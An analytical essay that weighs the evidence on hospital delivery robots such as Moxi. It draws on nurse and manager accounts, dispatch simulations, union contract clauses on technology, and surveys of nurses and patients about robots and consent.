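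Odessa Regional Medical Center in Texas had just brought in three robots when NBC Palm Springs covered them in *Robot Nurses Are Now on the Job at a Texas Hospital* (2026). Jami Brothers, the emergency room director, said that everybody was excited and that Moxi had been carrying laboratory specimens all day. Good Samaritan's nurses wouldn't trust it with that job. The robots may have improved since 2023, Odessa's building may be easier to get around, or the staff there may not yet have had a sample go missing.

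The CBS and NBC stories quote managers, the vendor and outside experts, but nobody identified as a bedside nurse with no management role. NBC Palm Springs reported that fears about jobs hadn't spread among the staff, but it quoted only one staff member, Brothers. Executives at MultiCare had sounded just as pleased after three and a half months.

The long-running deployments in Los Angeles and Rochester deserve more weight than the launch in Odessa, because a hospital that keeps paying a recurring fee for two or three years probably gets something for its money. That benefit may not be the one nurses would have chosen. Wilbert's remark about overtime and Altaras's comment that Moxi "costs less per hour than any of our people" both compare the robot with paid staff. Altaras insisted that Moxi wasn't replacing anyone, and there is no evidence that it did. But a manager who values a robot because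 it is cheaper than an employee has a reason to keep it even if nurses find it only slightly helpful.

### Three pilots in Texas

The most detailed favourable account is an older study, Tietze and McBride's *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice* (2020). It covers three pilots, each lasting about a month, and was done for the American Nurses Association, a professional body that worked with Diligent on the project. The hospitals volunteered, had a reputation for innovation and were within reach of Diligent's office in Austin. The researchers spent six to eight hours at each hospital, interviewing nurses, care assistants and nursing managers.

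| | Dallas | Galveston | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neurology, 21 beds | Medical-surgical, 16 beds | Medical-surgical, 20 beds |
| Type of project | Technology pilot | Formal research study | Quality improvement |
| Some of Moxi's tasks | Water, supply kits, specimens on nights and weekends | Linen, everyday supplies, restocking | Linen, supplies, checking fall-risk signs |
| Reported time saved | About 5 minutes per nurse per patient | None given | Possibly 3.5 hours a day for the unit |

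The time savings are hard to interpret. Tietze and McBride don't state what period the five minutes in Dallas covers. The Houston figure rests on Diligent's own count of over 1,150 tasks in a month. It works out to between five and six minutes a task, close to the figure implied by MultiCare's steps. It is unclear whether anyone subtracted the time staff spent supporting the robot. In Dallas, charge nurses, who run the ward during a shift, filled in forms listing what each patient would need, and Diligent's engineers used them to program the robot. Hospitals that rent a robot for years can't expect an engineer to reprogram it every shift.

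In Houston, the fall-risk sign outside each room also always matched the patient's record within 30 to 45 minutes of a change. That could help staff prevent falls, but the report doesn't include the number of falls. Linen costs went down at one hospital and up at another, because unused linen could go to the next patient if it was left outside the door but had to be washed if it was left inside the room.

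Tietze and McBride drew 33 categories from 119 staff comments and reported that seven of the categories (21.2%) concerned a positive effect on the work. In all, 15 categories were positive, 16 were neutral or negative, and two concerned mixed effects on supplies. The percentages count categories rather than comments, and a remark could form a category whether one person or 20 people made it, so the percentages don't measure how many of the staff were pleased. Some of the labels are also odd. For example, "We missed Moxi" is listed under neutral or negative.

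The comments are more useful. One nurse said that water was always available when Moxi was there, which made it easier to give medicines. Another could have done the job faster but preferred to leave it to Moxi and do something else. On one unit the day shift was so crowded that nothing could happen until 11 a.m. These comments fit with what happened at MultiCare. In Texas, Moxi mostly brought water, linen and routine supplies to a single unit, and a half-hour delay harmed nobody. In Dallas it took specimens to the laboratory only when the hospital was quieter. MultiCare's nurses needed items, some of them urgent, moved between floors on busy shifts.

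Staff in Texas reported that patients and families enjoyed the robot, but that some patients suspected its eyes were recording them. MultiCare's executives wrote that people posed for selfies with Moxi and mentioned the "cool robot" in patient surveys, and a patient at Cedars-Sinai asked whether it could come say hello after her surgery. Staff or managers reported all these reactions, and they are more likely to hear from a patient who likes the robot than from one who feels watched. It is reasonable to ask about recording, because Serve's chief executive has said that buying Diligent will help the company collect more data on moving around indoors. Patients have no way to check whether the robots film them for that purpose, though his statement doesn't mean that they do.

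Richard Booth, a nursing researcher whom Tietze and McBride interviewed, raised the concern that if a robot saves nurses time, managers may respond by giving each nurse more patients. Better engineering would make this problem worse. With the Dallas figure, a nurse with five patients would gain about 25 minutes, which a sixth patient would easily use up. The hospital would benefit, but the nurse would be at least as busy as before and the first five patients would get no extra attention. Tietze and McBride ask nursing leaders to protect the saved time. That is good advice, but it depends on the goodwill of people who would be tempted to use the time for more patients.

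### How far to trust each side

*Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* also describes how Stephanie Jesso, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, analyzed Reddit posts about Moxi. She found 19 users who said they had worked with the robot, and all of them were negative about it. People who are annoyed with a robot are much more likely to post about it than people who think it is fine, so this result is not conclusive.

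The effect of this bias depends on how much more likely unhappy nurses are to post. Suppose half of all nurses who have used Moxi dislike it, and those who dislike it are ten times as likely to post as the rest. Then ten out of every 11 posts would be negative, and 19 randomly chosen posts would all be negative about 16% of the time. If only a fifth of nurses disliked it, the same bias would produce 19 negative posts about once in 600 tries. The Reddit posts are therefore compatible with many nurses being satisfied but not posting, but they would be surprising if nearly everyone were as happy as the managers suggest. The calculation assumes the posts are independent, so it overstates the evidence if several of the users worked at the same hospital or were replying to one another.

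Proof News also asked 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi whether they still used it. Five confirmed that they did and nine didn't reply. The number still using it could be anywhere from five to 14, since a hospital may ignore a reporter whether or not it still uses the robot. The vendor's totals don't resolve this. Proof News gives nearly 100 robots as the number deployed since 2019, while *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses* gives nearly 100 as the number operating now. If the total counts all robots deployed since 2019, it may include MultiCare's 14.

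The union's account also needs some care. Nodell, who wrote the mock obituary, is the union's communications manager. She wrote that MultiCare had purchased the robots and used them for less than two years, but Diligent rents them out and Tacoma General had them for about 27 months. The obituary ends by asking for investment in safe staffing in place of flowers, which the union already wanted from MultiCare. Several nurses spoke to reporters anonymously, one for fear of retaliation. Their anonymity makes their stories harder to check, but it also suggests that nurses with complaints are under some pressure not to air them.

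The most reliable facts are those that people admitted against their own interest, such as management's statement that use was low. The worst gap is the lack of independent measurement. *The translation and implementation of robotics and embodied AI in healthcare*, an editorial, reports that reviewers found no peer-reviewed evidence that either Moxi or TUG is useful or effective, though many American hospitals have them. ChristianaCare, a health system in Delaware, planned a better study, with six robots and over 400 nurses on 11 units, to evaluate the effects on nurses, support staff, patients and the system. Such a study could show whether helping nurses made things worse for support staff. The outline published by the American Nurses Association contains no results.

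### What nurses have won in contracts

MultiCare's nurses could refuse to use Moxi, but they couldn't stop it from arriving. Bargaining can give staff a say earlier. Cathy Kennedy, president of the California Nurses Association, told Healthcare Brew that nurses needed strong contract language to influence whatever technology a hospital brought in.

The University of California's nurses got something close to this. Their contract covers about 25,000 nurses and runs from November 2025 to January 2030, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *25,000 U of California nurses ratify 4-year contract*. National Nurses United's summary, *UC nurses ratify new four-year contract*, says nurses are promised a "central role in selecting, designing, and validating new technology", including AI. A delivery robot should count as new technology even if nobody calls it AI. The promise also covers selection,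 the stage that MultiCare's nurses missed. Its effect when nurses and managers disagree depends largely on what "central role" means. A committee that must approve purchases would have such a role, but a hospital might argue that merely consulting a committee is enough.

Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions disagreed about when to involve staff in decisions about technology during the AI talks that led to their 2025 agreement. Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed the talks and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). The Alliance represents about 62,000 Kaiser employees, including nurses, technicians and service workers. It wanted staff involved from the moment someone defined the problem that the technology was supposed to solve. Management doubted that this was feasible, because some plans were confidential and many parts of Kaiser made decisions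 about technology.

The compromise has two parts. Nationally, a task force of five union and five management members hears about planned rollouts that affect several regions, discusses concerns and makes recommendations. The agreement also leaves the task force to work out how to involve staff early, which is the hardest question. Locally, Kaiser relies on more than 3,500 existing teams of frontline workers and managers, who will get training to suggest uses for technology. Kochan and colleagues describe no union veto in either part.

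The national task force and the local teams could both miss a robot like Moxi. A pilot in a few hospitals in one region might not reach the task force, and the local teams' main job under the agreement is to come up with ideas. A ward team could propose a robot or a better supply cupboard, which would have been an improvement on MultiCare's listening sessions. But it is less clear what the team could do about a robot that someone else had already ordered. Patients have no seats on the task force, although both sides named good patient care among their aims.

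Kochan and colleagues are enthusiastic about the agreement, and Kochan had a part in it. Before the negotiations, he presented both sides with a framework for involving workers. Their report is good evidence of what each side wanted, but it can't yet show whether the agreement changes what Kaiser buys.

Nurses in New York won narrower terms after a strike. More than 4,000 nurses walked out of NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals on 12 January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the deal they reached in February included raises of over 12% in three years, staffing improvements and, for the first time, safeguards on AI. The deal won 93% of the vote, according to HealthDay's *Final group of striking nurses returns to work in New York* (2026). AJMC (2026) reported that the contracts at Montefiore and Mount Sinai also included AI safeguards.

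The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which accuses the union of betraying the strikers, printed part of the NewYork-Presbyterian clause. If AI "directly causes a diminishment in the current levels of employees", management and the union must "meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts". The site's hostility to the union doesn't affect the quoted wording, and the site is right that this passage guarantees discussion but doesn't guarantee jobs.

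The clause would have had little effect in the robot cases so far. MultiCare's robots didn't reduce the number of nurses, so the clause wouldn't have triggered a meeting about escorts or blocked lifts. UCSF's robots let it hire about 30 fewer people, but staff numbers didn't fall. Even where jobs did disappear, management could argue that a tight budget had caused the cuts and the robot had only made them possible.

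The New York State Nurses Association says a later contract at NewYork-Presbyterian's Brooklyn Methodist Hospital has AI provisions that protect nurses' clinical judgement. The provisions matter for software that recommends treatment, but would rarely apply to a robot carrying linen. A nurse could perhaps invoke them when deciding that a blood sample was too urgent to send by robot.

German law gives staff a firmer right over a narrower subject. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body elected by the employees, before introducing equipment that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A robot with cameras that logs whose badge opened its drawer would probably qualify, and the council could then bargain over who sees the recordings. For other planned equipment, the employer generally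 only has to inform and consult the council. Public and church-run hospitals come under separate rules.

None of these technology clauses deals directly with Booth's worry that managers will turn saved time into more patients per nurse, but an ordinary staffing clause could. The Brooklyn Methodist contract also strengthened enforceable staffing standards and stopped the hospital from delaying disputes by rejecting arbitrators. If a contract limits how many patients a nurse can have, managers can't exceed that limit because a robot saves 25 minutes. They can still add patients for nurses who are below the limit, until those nurses reach it.

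## Trials and simulations that measure who gains

If a robot saves time, a limit on patients per nurse can protect that time. Vendors and hospitals mostly count the work a robot takes over, as MultiCare did when it counted steps. Few subtract the work the robot creates or check whether the people who gain time are also the ones who lose it.

### Who gains the minutes

For a single delivery, Siwek and Świetlicka calculate released staff time like this:

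$$R = T_{\text{manual}} - (T_{\text{walk}} + T_{\text{load}} + T_{\text{send}} + T_{\text{receive}} + T_{\text{clean}})$$

The first term is the time a manual delivery would have taken. The terms in brackets are the minutes staff spend walking to the robot, loading it, sending it off (including dealing with any fault), receiving the goods and cleaning the robot.

Suppose a porter needs 12 minutes to fetch a blood sample and take it to the laboratory. If a robot takes it instead, a nurse spends a minute walking to the robot, a minute loading it and two minutes sending it off. At the laboratory, a worker spends a minute walking to the robot, a minute unloading it and two minutes cleaning it.

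| Illustrative minutes | Without the robot | With the robot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter | 12 | 0 | 12 saved |
| Nurse | 0 | 4 | 4 lost |
| Laboratory worker | 0 | 4 | 4 lost |
| Everyone | 12 | 8 | 4 saved |

The hospital can truthfully report that the robot saved four minutes on a delivery, even though the nurse lost four minutes. If the ward sends ten samples a day this way, the hospital gains 40 minutes and the ward's nurses lose 40. A fault that takes 12 minutes to fix would cancel the savings from three deliveries.

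*Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a 2022 review, reports that a TUG robot carrying medicines from a pharmacy cut the time that pharmacy technicians spent on deliveries and saved an estimated $14,100 a year. But the technicians had also been sorting and storing the medicines, and that job now fell to the nurses, whose work would not appear in the pharmacy's accounts. The nurses were satisfied with the robot's reliability but dissatisfied with the extra work.

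Supporting a robot can also take up the time it saves the same group of staff. *Evaluation of Robotic Systems on Cytotoxic Drug Preparation* describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which a robot that prepares cancer drugs cut the pharmacists' workload by two hours. The pharmacy still needed as many staff as before, because somebody had to operate the robot.

### Seven months on a nuclear medicine ward

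Warmbein and Sehn (2025) tested a delivery robot for seven months on a nuclear medicine ward at Munich's university hospital. Patients there stay isolated in their rooms for 48 hours after treatment, so a robot that brought them water might reduce both staff's exposure to radiation and the distance they walked. The robot, Jeeves, was originally a moving minibar for hotels and had four refrigerated drawers. Patients asked for things through a phone app, which sent requests for water, towels, cool packs and toothbrushes to the robot and everything else to the nurses or service assistants.

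The researchers took baseline measurements, then added the app in the second month and the robot in the third. In each round of measurement they followed one nurse per shift for six shifts and recorded every walk as short (under 10 metres), medium or long (30 metres or more). Staff on those shifts rated their stress and interruptions from 0 to 20, and filled in 172 questionnaires in all. Nurses also wore radiation meters.

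The robot and the app had no direct effect on how far the nurses walked or how stressed they felt, and the nurses' radiation dose didn't change. The only significant difference was that walks were shorter near the end of the robot trial than in the month with the app alone. That comparison overstates the robot's benefit, because the share of long walks had risen when the app was introduced. Walk lengths near the end of the robot trial were not significantly different from those before either technology was in use.

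Jeeves may have handled too few requests to noticeably reduce nurses' walking. Patients sent 657 requests through the app in six months. Three quarters were for service items, which is roughly three a day. If each of those saved somebody a 60-metre round trip, staff walked about 180 metres less a day. By the researchers' rough measure, a nurse walked around 660 metres per shift, and two or three nurses worked each daytime shift, so even in the best case the saving was about 5% of the nurses' walking. On weekdays the two service assistants would have run many of those errands anyway. The researchers could easily have missed an effect of that size by observing six shifts per round.

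The study is therefore weak evidence that delivery robots can't reduce walking, but better evidence that a robot can run for months on a real ward without making much difference to anyone's shift. The companies behind the robot and the app were partners in the project, according to a press release from idw, a German science news service. The manufacturer's operators were on the ward whenever the robot was, though in the last month they only stood by for emergencies. A hospital that bought the robot would have to find its own people for that work. Staff also had the extra work of explaining the technology to patients and setting up the app for them.

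Patients may have gained the most, since they could get a bottle of water without ringing for a nurse, but the researchers didn't examine the effects on patients in detail.

The stress scores also show that such data are easy to misread. Median stress was 5 on shifts with service assistants and 2 on shifts without them, but the assistants presumably didn't cause the difference. They worked on weekdays, when the ward admitted and discharged patients, and the shifts without them were at weekends.

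### Replaying the requests of a Freiburg hospital

A simulation can give the robots more work than Jeeves had and can test several rules on the same day's requests. Siwek and Świetlicka's runs like this:

1. The program picks one of 92 recorded days at random. An average day has 360 transport requests, each with its real time, starting point and destination.
2. It gives every request a type. Specimens make up 40%, medicines 30%, supplies 20% and instruments 10%. Deadlines range from 25 minutes for specimens to two hours for supplies.
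3. As each request comes in, the dispatcher forecasts what would happen to all the waiting work if a porter carried the item, and what would happen if one of two robots did. The forecast includes the time staff would spend supporting the robot.
4. The dispatcher picks the option with the least weighted lateness. If there is a tie, it picks the one that finishes the work soonest, and if that is also a tie, it sends a porter.
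5. The program then plays out the delivery with random congestion and occasional robot faults. Depending on the scenario, other duties keep staff busy for none of their time, 40% of it or 80% of it.

The researchers compared this forecast rule with several others, including one that chose about as many requests for the robots, but at random. Without that comparison, a rule could appear to choose requests well just because it used the robots less.

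| Rule | Robot deliveries a day | Calls to staff a day | Deliveries that began with no porter idle | Staff minutes released a day | Weighted lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People carry everything | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.97 |
| Forecast rule | 2.6 | 6.5 | 46% | 12 | 1.08 |
| Forecast rule, only if staff are idle | 1.4 | 3.6 | 21% | 6.5 | 0.99 |
| Random choice | 2.7 | 6.7 | 18% | 14 | 1.12 |
| Forecast that ignores support work | 6.6 | 16.5 | 27% | 31 | 1.24 |
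| Robot whenever staff at both ends are idle and it should be on time | 40.8 | 100 | – | 205 | 1.80 |

Weighted lateness is the average number of minutes late per request, with each minute for specimens counted as four. The percentages in the fourth column come from the scenarios in which porters did at least some of the support work.

The 46% follows from the rule's goal of minimising lateness, even though the rule takes support work into account. If porters are free, one of them can carry the item faster than a robot, so there is little reason to use a robot. When every porter is out and requests are piling up, the forecast is that a robot could start one of the deliveries sooner. But the robot also needs a porter to load it, so it has to wait along with the other requests. When porters did all the support work, 56% of the forecast rule's robot deliveries were late, compared with about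 5% of all requests.

A forecast that leaves out support work makes this mistake more often. The researchers limited such a forecast to about as many robot deliveries as the forecast rule made. With porters doing all the support work, it gave robots the most urgent items when nobody was free to load them. Specimens made up 95% of the items it gave to robots, and 96% of those deliveries were late.

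The third rule in the table fixes much of this by checking that one idle worker is available to load the robot and another to receive it. If not, a porter takes the item. This check almost halved the calls to staff and reduced lateness further, mostly because it used the robots less. It also halved the staff time released. Because the researchers added the check after seeing where the forecast rule went wrong, it should be tested on another hospital's requests.

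Average lateness was still lowest when people carried everything. This advantage came entirely from the scenarios in which other duties took up 80% of staff time, where the forecast rule was 23% worse. In the other scenarios there was no detectable difference, but the robots carried fewer than one request in 100.

The last rule in the table used the robots much more, which freed nearly three and a half hours of staff time a day. But the share of late requests rose from 5.0% to 8.3%, or about 12 more late deliveries a day. The hospital would gain roughly 17 staff minutes for each extra late delivery. A manager who has to cut staff hours might accept that, but a patient waiting for a test result probably wouldn't.

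### Released time and real relief

Released staff time can increase without any relief for porters. When porters did all the support work, using the forecast that ignored this work released 31 minutes of staff time a day, according to the formula. But deliveries and support together took 11 more minutes a day from the porters' other duties than if they had carried everything themselves. The formula ignores timing, and the support work tended to come when those other duties were due.

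The porters did gain when other people supported the robots. In one arrangement, the researchers put a worker at each of 95 locations, day and night, to load and receive the robots. Under the forecast rule, the porters got back 55 minutes a day for their other duties, while the local workers lost only about two minutes in total.

The model counts only the minutes each call takes from local workers, who stand for ward and laboratory staff. By that measure the trade is excellent, but a one-minute call to a nurse who is preparing medicines can have effects beyond the lost minute. Siwek and Świetlicka cite hospital research that associates interruptions of nurses with medication errors.

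Short staffing made the robots less useful. When the researchers cut the roster from 62 porters to 44, the robots' disadvantage compared with human transport more than doubled, because the robots needed help from the same few people. Adding a box at the destination, where a robot could leave its load without anyone there to receive it, halved that gap and increased the staff time the robots freed by about a third. The model did not include the work of emptying the box.

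### How much depends on the assumptions

The Freiburg records contain real requests and routes, but they don't show what anyone was carrying, how urgent it was or how many porters were on duty. The researchers had to assume the rest, including the robots' speed and loading time. Nobody has checked the model against a real fleet.

Their companion paper, *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, shows how much such choices can matter. In an early version, support work took none of the porters' time, and two robots reduced lateness in 99% of 2,048 paired runs. In a later version, porters had to do the support work during their shifts, and two robots increased the share of late requests by 0.37 percentage points. The staffing and the dispatch rule had also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of support work, but the paper attributes the reversal to scheduling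 that work. A vendor could make robots look much better by leaving support work out of a simulation, without falsifying anything.

The number of lifts mattered even more. In one scenario without robots, 55% of deliveries were late with two lifts and 3% with four. With two lifts, no dispatch rule in the paper's main comparison changed lateness by more than 1.4 percentage points, so a hospital in that position should spend its money on lifts.

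The mix of tasks is the least certain assumption. The companion paper tried one mix with 84% specimens, based partly on counts of laboratory records, although one tube of blood can produce many records. In an early experiment, 6.7% of human deliveries were late with that mix, compared with 1.7% when specimens made up 40%. We therefore can't use the simulation to predict how many deliveries would be late in Freiburg. The finding about busy porters is less sensitive to the mix. When Siwek and Świetlicka halved the share of specimens to 20%, 48% of robot deliveries under the forecast rule still started when no porter was idle, compared with 20% under random choice.

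The fourfold weight on specimens was not tested in the same way. With that weight, the dispatcher would make three medicines five minutes late to avoid making one specimen equally late. That could be right for an emergency blood test but wrong for a routine one if one of the medicines is for pain. The unweighted share of late requests also favours people over the forecast rule, at 4.98% against 5.16%, but the dispatcher still used the weight when making its choices. If a hospital weighted medicines and specimens equally, its robots might carry different items at different times.

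### A robot that learned from experts

Priorities that a robot learns from examples are harder to dispute than the number four in Siwek and Świetlicka's formula, which anyone can read. Gombolay and colleagues (2018), in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, tested a robot that learned from experts' demonstrations to make recommendations on running a labour ward. A resource nurse normally coordinates such a ward, deciding for instance which nurse looks after which patient and who goes to which room.

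In the experiment, nurses and doctors received good and bad recommendations from either the robot or a computer, and accepted 90% of the good ones. They made about as many mistakes with the robot's advice as with the computer's, despite a worry that people would trust a robot too readily because it has a body. When the quality of the advice changed partway through, they adjusted better with the robot. The researchers then demonstrated the robot with resource nurses on a real labour ward.

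The robot learned the judgement of the experts who demonstrated the task. A 90% acceptance rate is good evidence that its advice resembled what other clinicians would have done, but much weaker evidence that the advice was best for the patients or that the nurses who had to carry out the plan would have thought it fair. Suppose coordinators tend to give an extra patient to whichever nurse complains least. A robot that copies them will do the same, and other coordinators will find its advice sensible. The nurse with the extra patient would have grounds to object only after noticing a pattern over many shifts.

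There is still a strong case for learning from experts, because coordinators know things that nobody would think to put in a formula, such as which two patients shouldn't share a nurse. In a fairer test, the nurses who receive the assignments would also rate them, and researchers would track what happened to the patients.

### When a robot asks for help

In the Freiburg simulation, every worker answers every call, but *A Long-Term Autonomous Robot at a Care Hospital* (Hebesberger, Koertner and colleagues, 2017) reports that people in a Vienna care hospital didn't always do so. "Long-term" refers to the developers' goal of a robot that could run for long periods without a technician. The trial lasted 15 days in 2014. A robot 1.75 metres tall patrolled the busy ground floor, checked that certain doors were shut and offered passers-by information about the project. It worked on its own for 39%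 of the time available.

When the robot got lost, it called for help, and someone had to push it back to the middle of the corridor. Six of the ten staff the researchers interviewed had experienced this. Two helped the robot, and the other four went to get somebody else because they didn't know what to do or were afraid of damaging it. Those four calls each involved at least two people, whereas a simulation would count each call as a few minutes for one worker.

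The researchers also received 70 questionnaires from a staff of about 465. Of the 66 who answered a question about sharing their workplace with a robot, 35 rather liked the idea and 31 rather didn't, though the abstract describes staff as unwilling. About two thirds thought robots would generally be useful in care. This robot did no work for the staff yet, so their answers are mostly about what a robot might do.

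Many of the 350 or so residents had severe dementia and couldn't have filled in a questionnaire, so the researchers watched people with the robot for 12 hours. In the staff survey, 87% of those who answered thought the robot's volume was fine, but the researchers saw older people holding their heads close to the robot to hear it and squinting at the small print on its screen. If they had relied on the survey, they would have concluded that the volume suited everyone.

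### Robots against human carriers

Few hospitals have directly compared robots with the people who would otherwise make the deliveries. At one Chinese hospital, one staff member operated two robots that took infusion bags from the pharmacy to five wards. *Application of information-intelligence technologies in pharmacy intravenous admixture services* reports that the robots were far slower than people and had no passage of their own, so the pharmacy still relied mainly on human carriers to get infusions to the wards on time.

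Newer robots may do better. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, also from China, describes robots that were meant to replace a large part of manual delivery. They travel at two metres a second, more than twice as fast as the simulated robots, and can carry loads for four departments at once. Pharmacy staff still load the boxes and enter the destinations. But in the Freiburg model, robots as fast as people did worse overall because the dispatcher used them more and they needed more support.

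Li and colleagues (2026) compared manual and robot delivery of drugs and specimens for six months at a single centre. Such a comparison can capture breakdowns, habits and lift queues that modellers would have to estimate in a simulation. *A State Based Dispatch Controller* calls the study useful evidence that robot delivery is feasible, but cautions that such results depend on the tasks, the building, the handover procedures and the economic assumptions. The handover procedures matter most for the question of who gains, because shifting the unloading to nurses can make robots cheaper than porters in a trial.

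### Agreement and conflict with the ethnographies

The measurements support the ethnographers' findings on timing. Mutlu and Forlizzi found that the same TUG fitted in on one kind of ward but caused resentment on another, where staff had less tolerance for interruptions. The Freiburg simulation produced a similar split, although it didn't model staff feelings. The same robots following the same rule did no detectable harm when staff had time to spare, but delayed deliveries when staff were busy.

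In the simulation, a robot helped least when staff were short, unless someone other than the overstretched staff could load and receive it. This also gives a reason to doubt the usual argument for buying robots, which is that they help with staff shortages. MultiCare, for example, brought in Moxi partly because it was short of nurses.

The results differ on how much the robots bother staff. Porters in Sønderborg poured food into their robots, while the median stress score on the Munich ward was 4 out of 20 and barely changed. The settings explain much of the difference. The Munich patients were stable and confined to their rooms, the corridor had few visitors, and the manufacturer's employees were there to deal with problems. A questionnaire about a whole shift could also miss a few infuriating minutes that an observer in the corridor would record.

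Findings also conflict on whether robots give nurses more time for patients. Nurses on the Swedish ward with RobCab reportedly had more time for individual care. One experiment in the Freiburg companion paper measured porters' idle time between deliveries, counting only stretches of at least ten minutes. The researchers chose that cut-off themselves and did not base it on how long a clinical task takes. With two robots, porters had 11.5 fewer such minutes a day per 100 beds, and that figure leaves out the roughly 56 minutes they spent supporting the robots. This result covers porters only, so the Swedish nurses may still have had more time. Finding out would require a record of what nurses do with the time a robot saves them.

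## Interviews, surveys and co-design with nurses and patients

Researchers have to ask nurses what they would have liked to do with the time a robot saves, and whether they wanted the robot at all, because even a complete record of how they spend that time wouldn't show either. So far, researchers have asked nurses much more often than patients, and usually before either group had worked with a robot.

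### What nurses want robots to do

Tan and colleagues interviewed nurses on four general medical wards of a public hospital in Singapore, who had been nurses for just under three years on average. They hoped robots would help with the heavy and tedious parts of the job by lifting and turning patients, fetching water and looking up information at the bedside. One said this would "help reserve our brain power for more critical things".

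The nurses asked for help with lifting, but the robots in their hospital's pilots did other jobs, such as carrying supplies and playing educational videos for patients. A manager could truthfully say that the nurses were open to robots and then buy one that carries linen instead of one that helps with lifting.

Intensive care staff in the United States had similar wishes. For *Clinicians’ Perceptions and Potential Applications of Robotics for Task Automation*, Song, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven nurses, six doctors and two advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) from five hospitals in the Southeast. The participants named 78 tasks a robot might help with. Fifty involved direct patient care, and only 19 were indirect jobs such as cleaning and delivering supplies. When asked to rank tasks, they favoured a personal assistant, glucose checks and repositioning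 patients in bed. They preferred to keep control of ventilators.

Four of the six doctors but only one of the seven nurses had come across a non-surgical robot in healthcare. Song and colleagues found no significant difference between the professions in how often they raised each topic. This test could not detect whether nurses and doctors took opposite sides on a topic such as privacy. It also had only about three statements for each combination of topic and profession, which is too few to rule out much.

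For *Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert (2026) had 30 people try a robot in a mock ward at the Charité hospital in Berlin, with a nurses' office, two patient rooms and a storeroom. Twenty-five participants worked in nursing and five used to. They took turns playing nurse and patient while the robot, which was 175 centimetres tall, brought messages, small items and drinks. They gave it a median of 20 out of 21 for usability and 224.5 out of 300 for their intention to use it. Ratings of its usefulness varied more, from 6 to 28 on a scale of 4 to 28.

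These are good scores, but the conditions favored the robot. The participants were volunteers who had just received training, the session lasted about 90 minutes, and research staff handled some deliveries. The researchers had also helped develop the robot's tasks.

The robot's top speed was 1.4 kilometres an hour because earlier research had found that care staff felt safer and more comfortable when a robot approached slowly. That is about a third of the walking speed that Siwek and Świetlicka assume, so a 30-metre trip would take 77 seconds instead of 25. Unlike the porters in Sønderborg, nobody in the laboratory got stuck behind the robot.

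### What nurses worry about

Several of the Singapore nurses feared they would come to rely on a robot that might fail. They wanted to be able to override it, and they didn't want it to comfort or counsel patients. One asked, "Will it be a helping hand or extra workload for us?" They also questioned whether an expensive robot that did very little would be worth the money, a question researchers tend to leave to managers. Their conditions were training during working hours, small pilots first and quick technical help.

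Nurses in Egypt were more doubtful. *Are nurses and patients willing to work with service robots in healthcare?* (El-Gazar, Abdelhafez and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 306 nurses and 467 patients at three public hospitals in Port Said, and interviewed 16 nurses. Fourteen of the 16 doubted that a robot could cope with critically ill patients, and 12 raised concerns about its lack of empathy or flexibility. Eleven didn't know how the work would be divided or who would answer for a robot's mistakes. Nine were afraid for their jobs. Eight thought robots could be useful in special settings such as radiology, where they could reduce staff's exposure to radiation.

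People can fear for jobs and still want to use a robot. In Berlin, worries about robots' effects on society, including job losses and less human contact, averaged 4.5 out of 7 and had no significant relationship with the intention to use the robot. A nurse could therefore be glad of the robot on a busy shift and still want a union contract that limits how management uses it, but an acceptance score would reflect only the nurse's support.

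The American clinicians disagreed about cameras. One worried about recordings "being used against staff", while three thought anyone who followed the rules had nothing to fear. Five believed robots with cameras and microphones would increase the risk to patients' privacy, but three pointed out that intensive care patients already lie behind glass walls so that staff can watch them. Even so, a patient may accept a nurse looking in but object to a recording that a manager or a vendor could watch later.

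### What patients in Port Said thought

The Port Said patients' willingness to use service robots averaged 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5, lower than the nurses' average of 2.65 for intention to accept robots. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the nurses answered three questions and the patients answered 36 different ones. Both averages were below the scales' midpoint of 3, so both groups leaned against robots on average, although El-Gazar and colleagues describe the nurses' score as moderate.

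Patients gave their highest scores, 2.80, to questions about feelings, although the nurses talked a lot about robots' lack of human warmth. Patients gave about 2.0 to questions about how well robots would perform and about the practical conditions for using them. They seem to have doubted that robots would be much use, and a friendlier voice or face wouldn't fix that. The wording of the questions may explain some of the difference, but nobody interviewed the patients to find out.

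None of these patients had experience with robots, and the survey asked about service robots in general, so some may have pictured a robot nurse. They might have answered differently if asked about a cabinet on wheels that brings towels, like the one on the nuclear medicine ward in Munich.

### Consent and the right to decline

Patients might be more willing to use a robot if they could refuse it, according to health workers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). The online survey covered 298 people with professional ties to healthcare in the United States, Mexico and Chile. Respondents watched videos of robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs and assist with walking. Some wrote that patients should give informed consent and be free to decide whether to use a robot. One suggested asking a relative if the patient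 had dementia.

For *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence*, Bai, Ding and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people, only one of them a patient, who had spent 14 weeks designing healthcare robots. Four of the nine said that hospitals shouldn't impose robots on every patient. One of the four, a programmer, would ask "are you comfortable with robots—yes or no?" and leave out those who said no. The researchers recommend letting people opt in and decide when and how to deal with a robot.

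Many of the health workers in the online survey were uneasy about robots in psychiatric and children's wards because they thought patients there might not understand the machine and could be frightened or hurt. They were particularly worried about getting valid consent from psychiatric patients. This worry is reasonable, but the health workers were responding to videos, and none of these studies set out to ask psychiatric patients. Many people with a mental illness can decide whether they want a robot in the room. If staff assume they can't, they may send a robot to someone who would have refused it, or withhold one from someone who would prefer it to being lifted by a stranger.

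How a hospital asks for consent also matters. One suggestion from the American intensive care staff was to mention robots on the treatment consent form. This would tell patients about the robot, but someone who urgently needs intensive care can't realistically object to one line of the form. Asking separately, just before the robot is used, would give conscious patients more of a choice, but it wouldn't help people who meet a robot in a corridor or lift.

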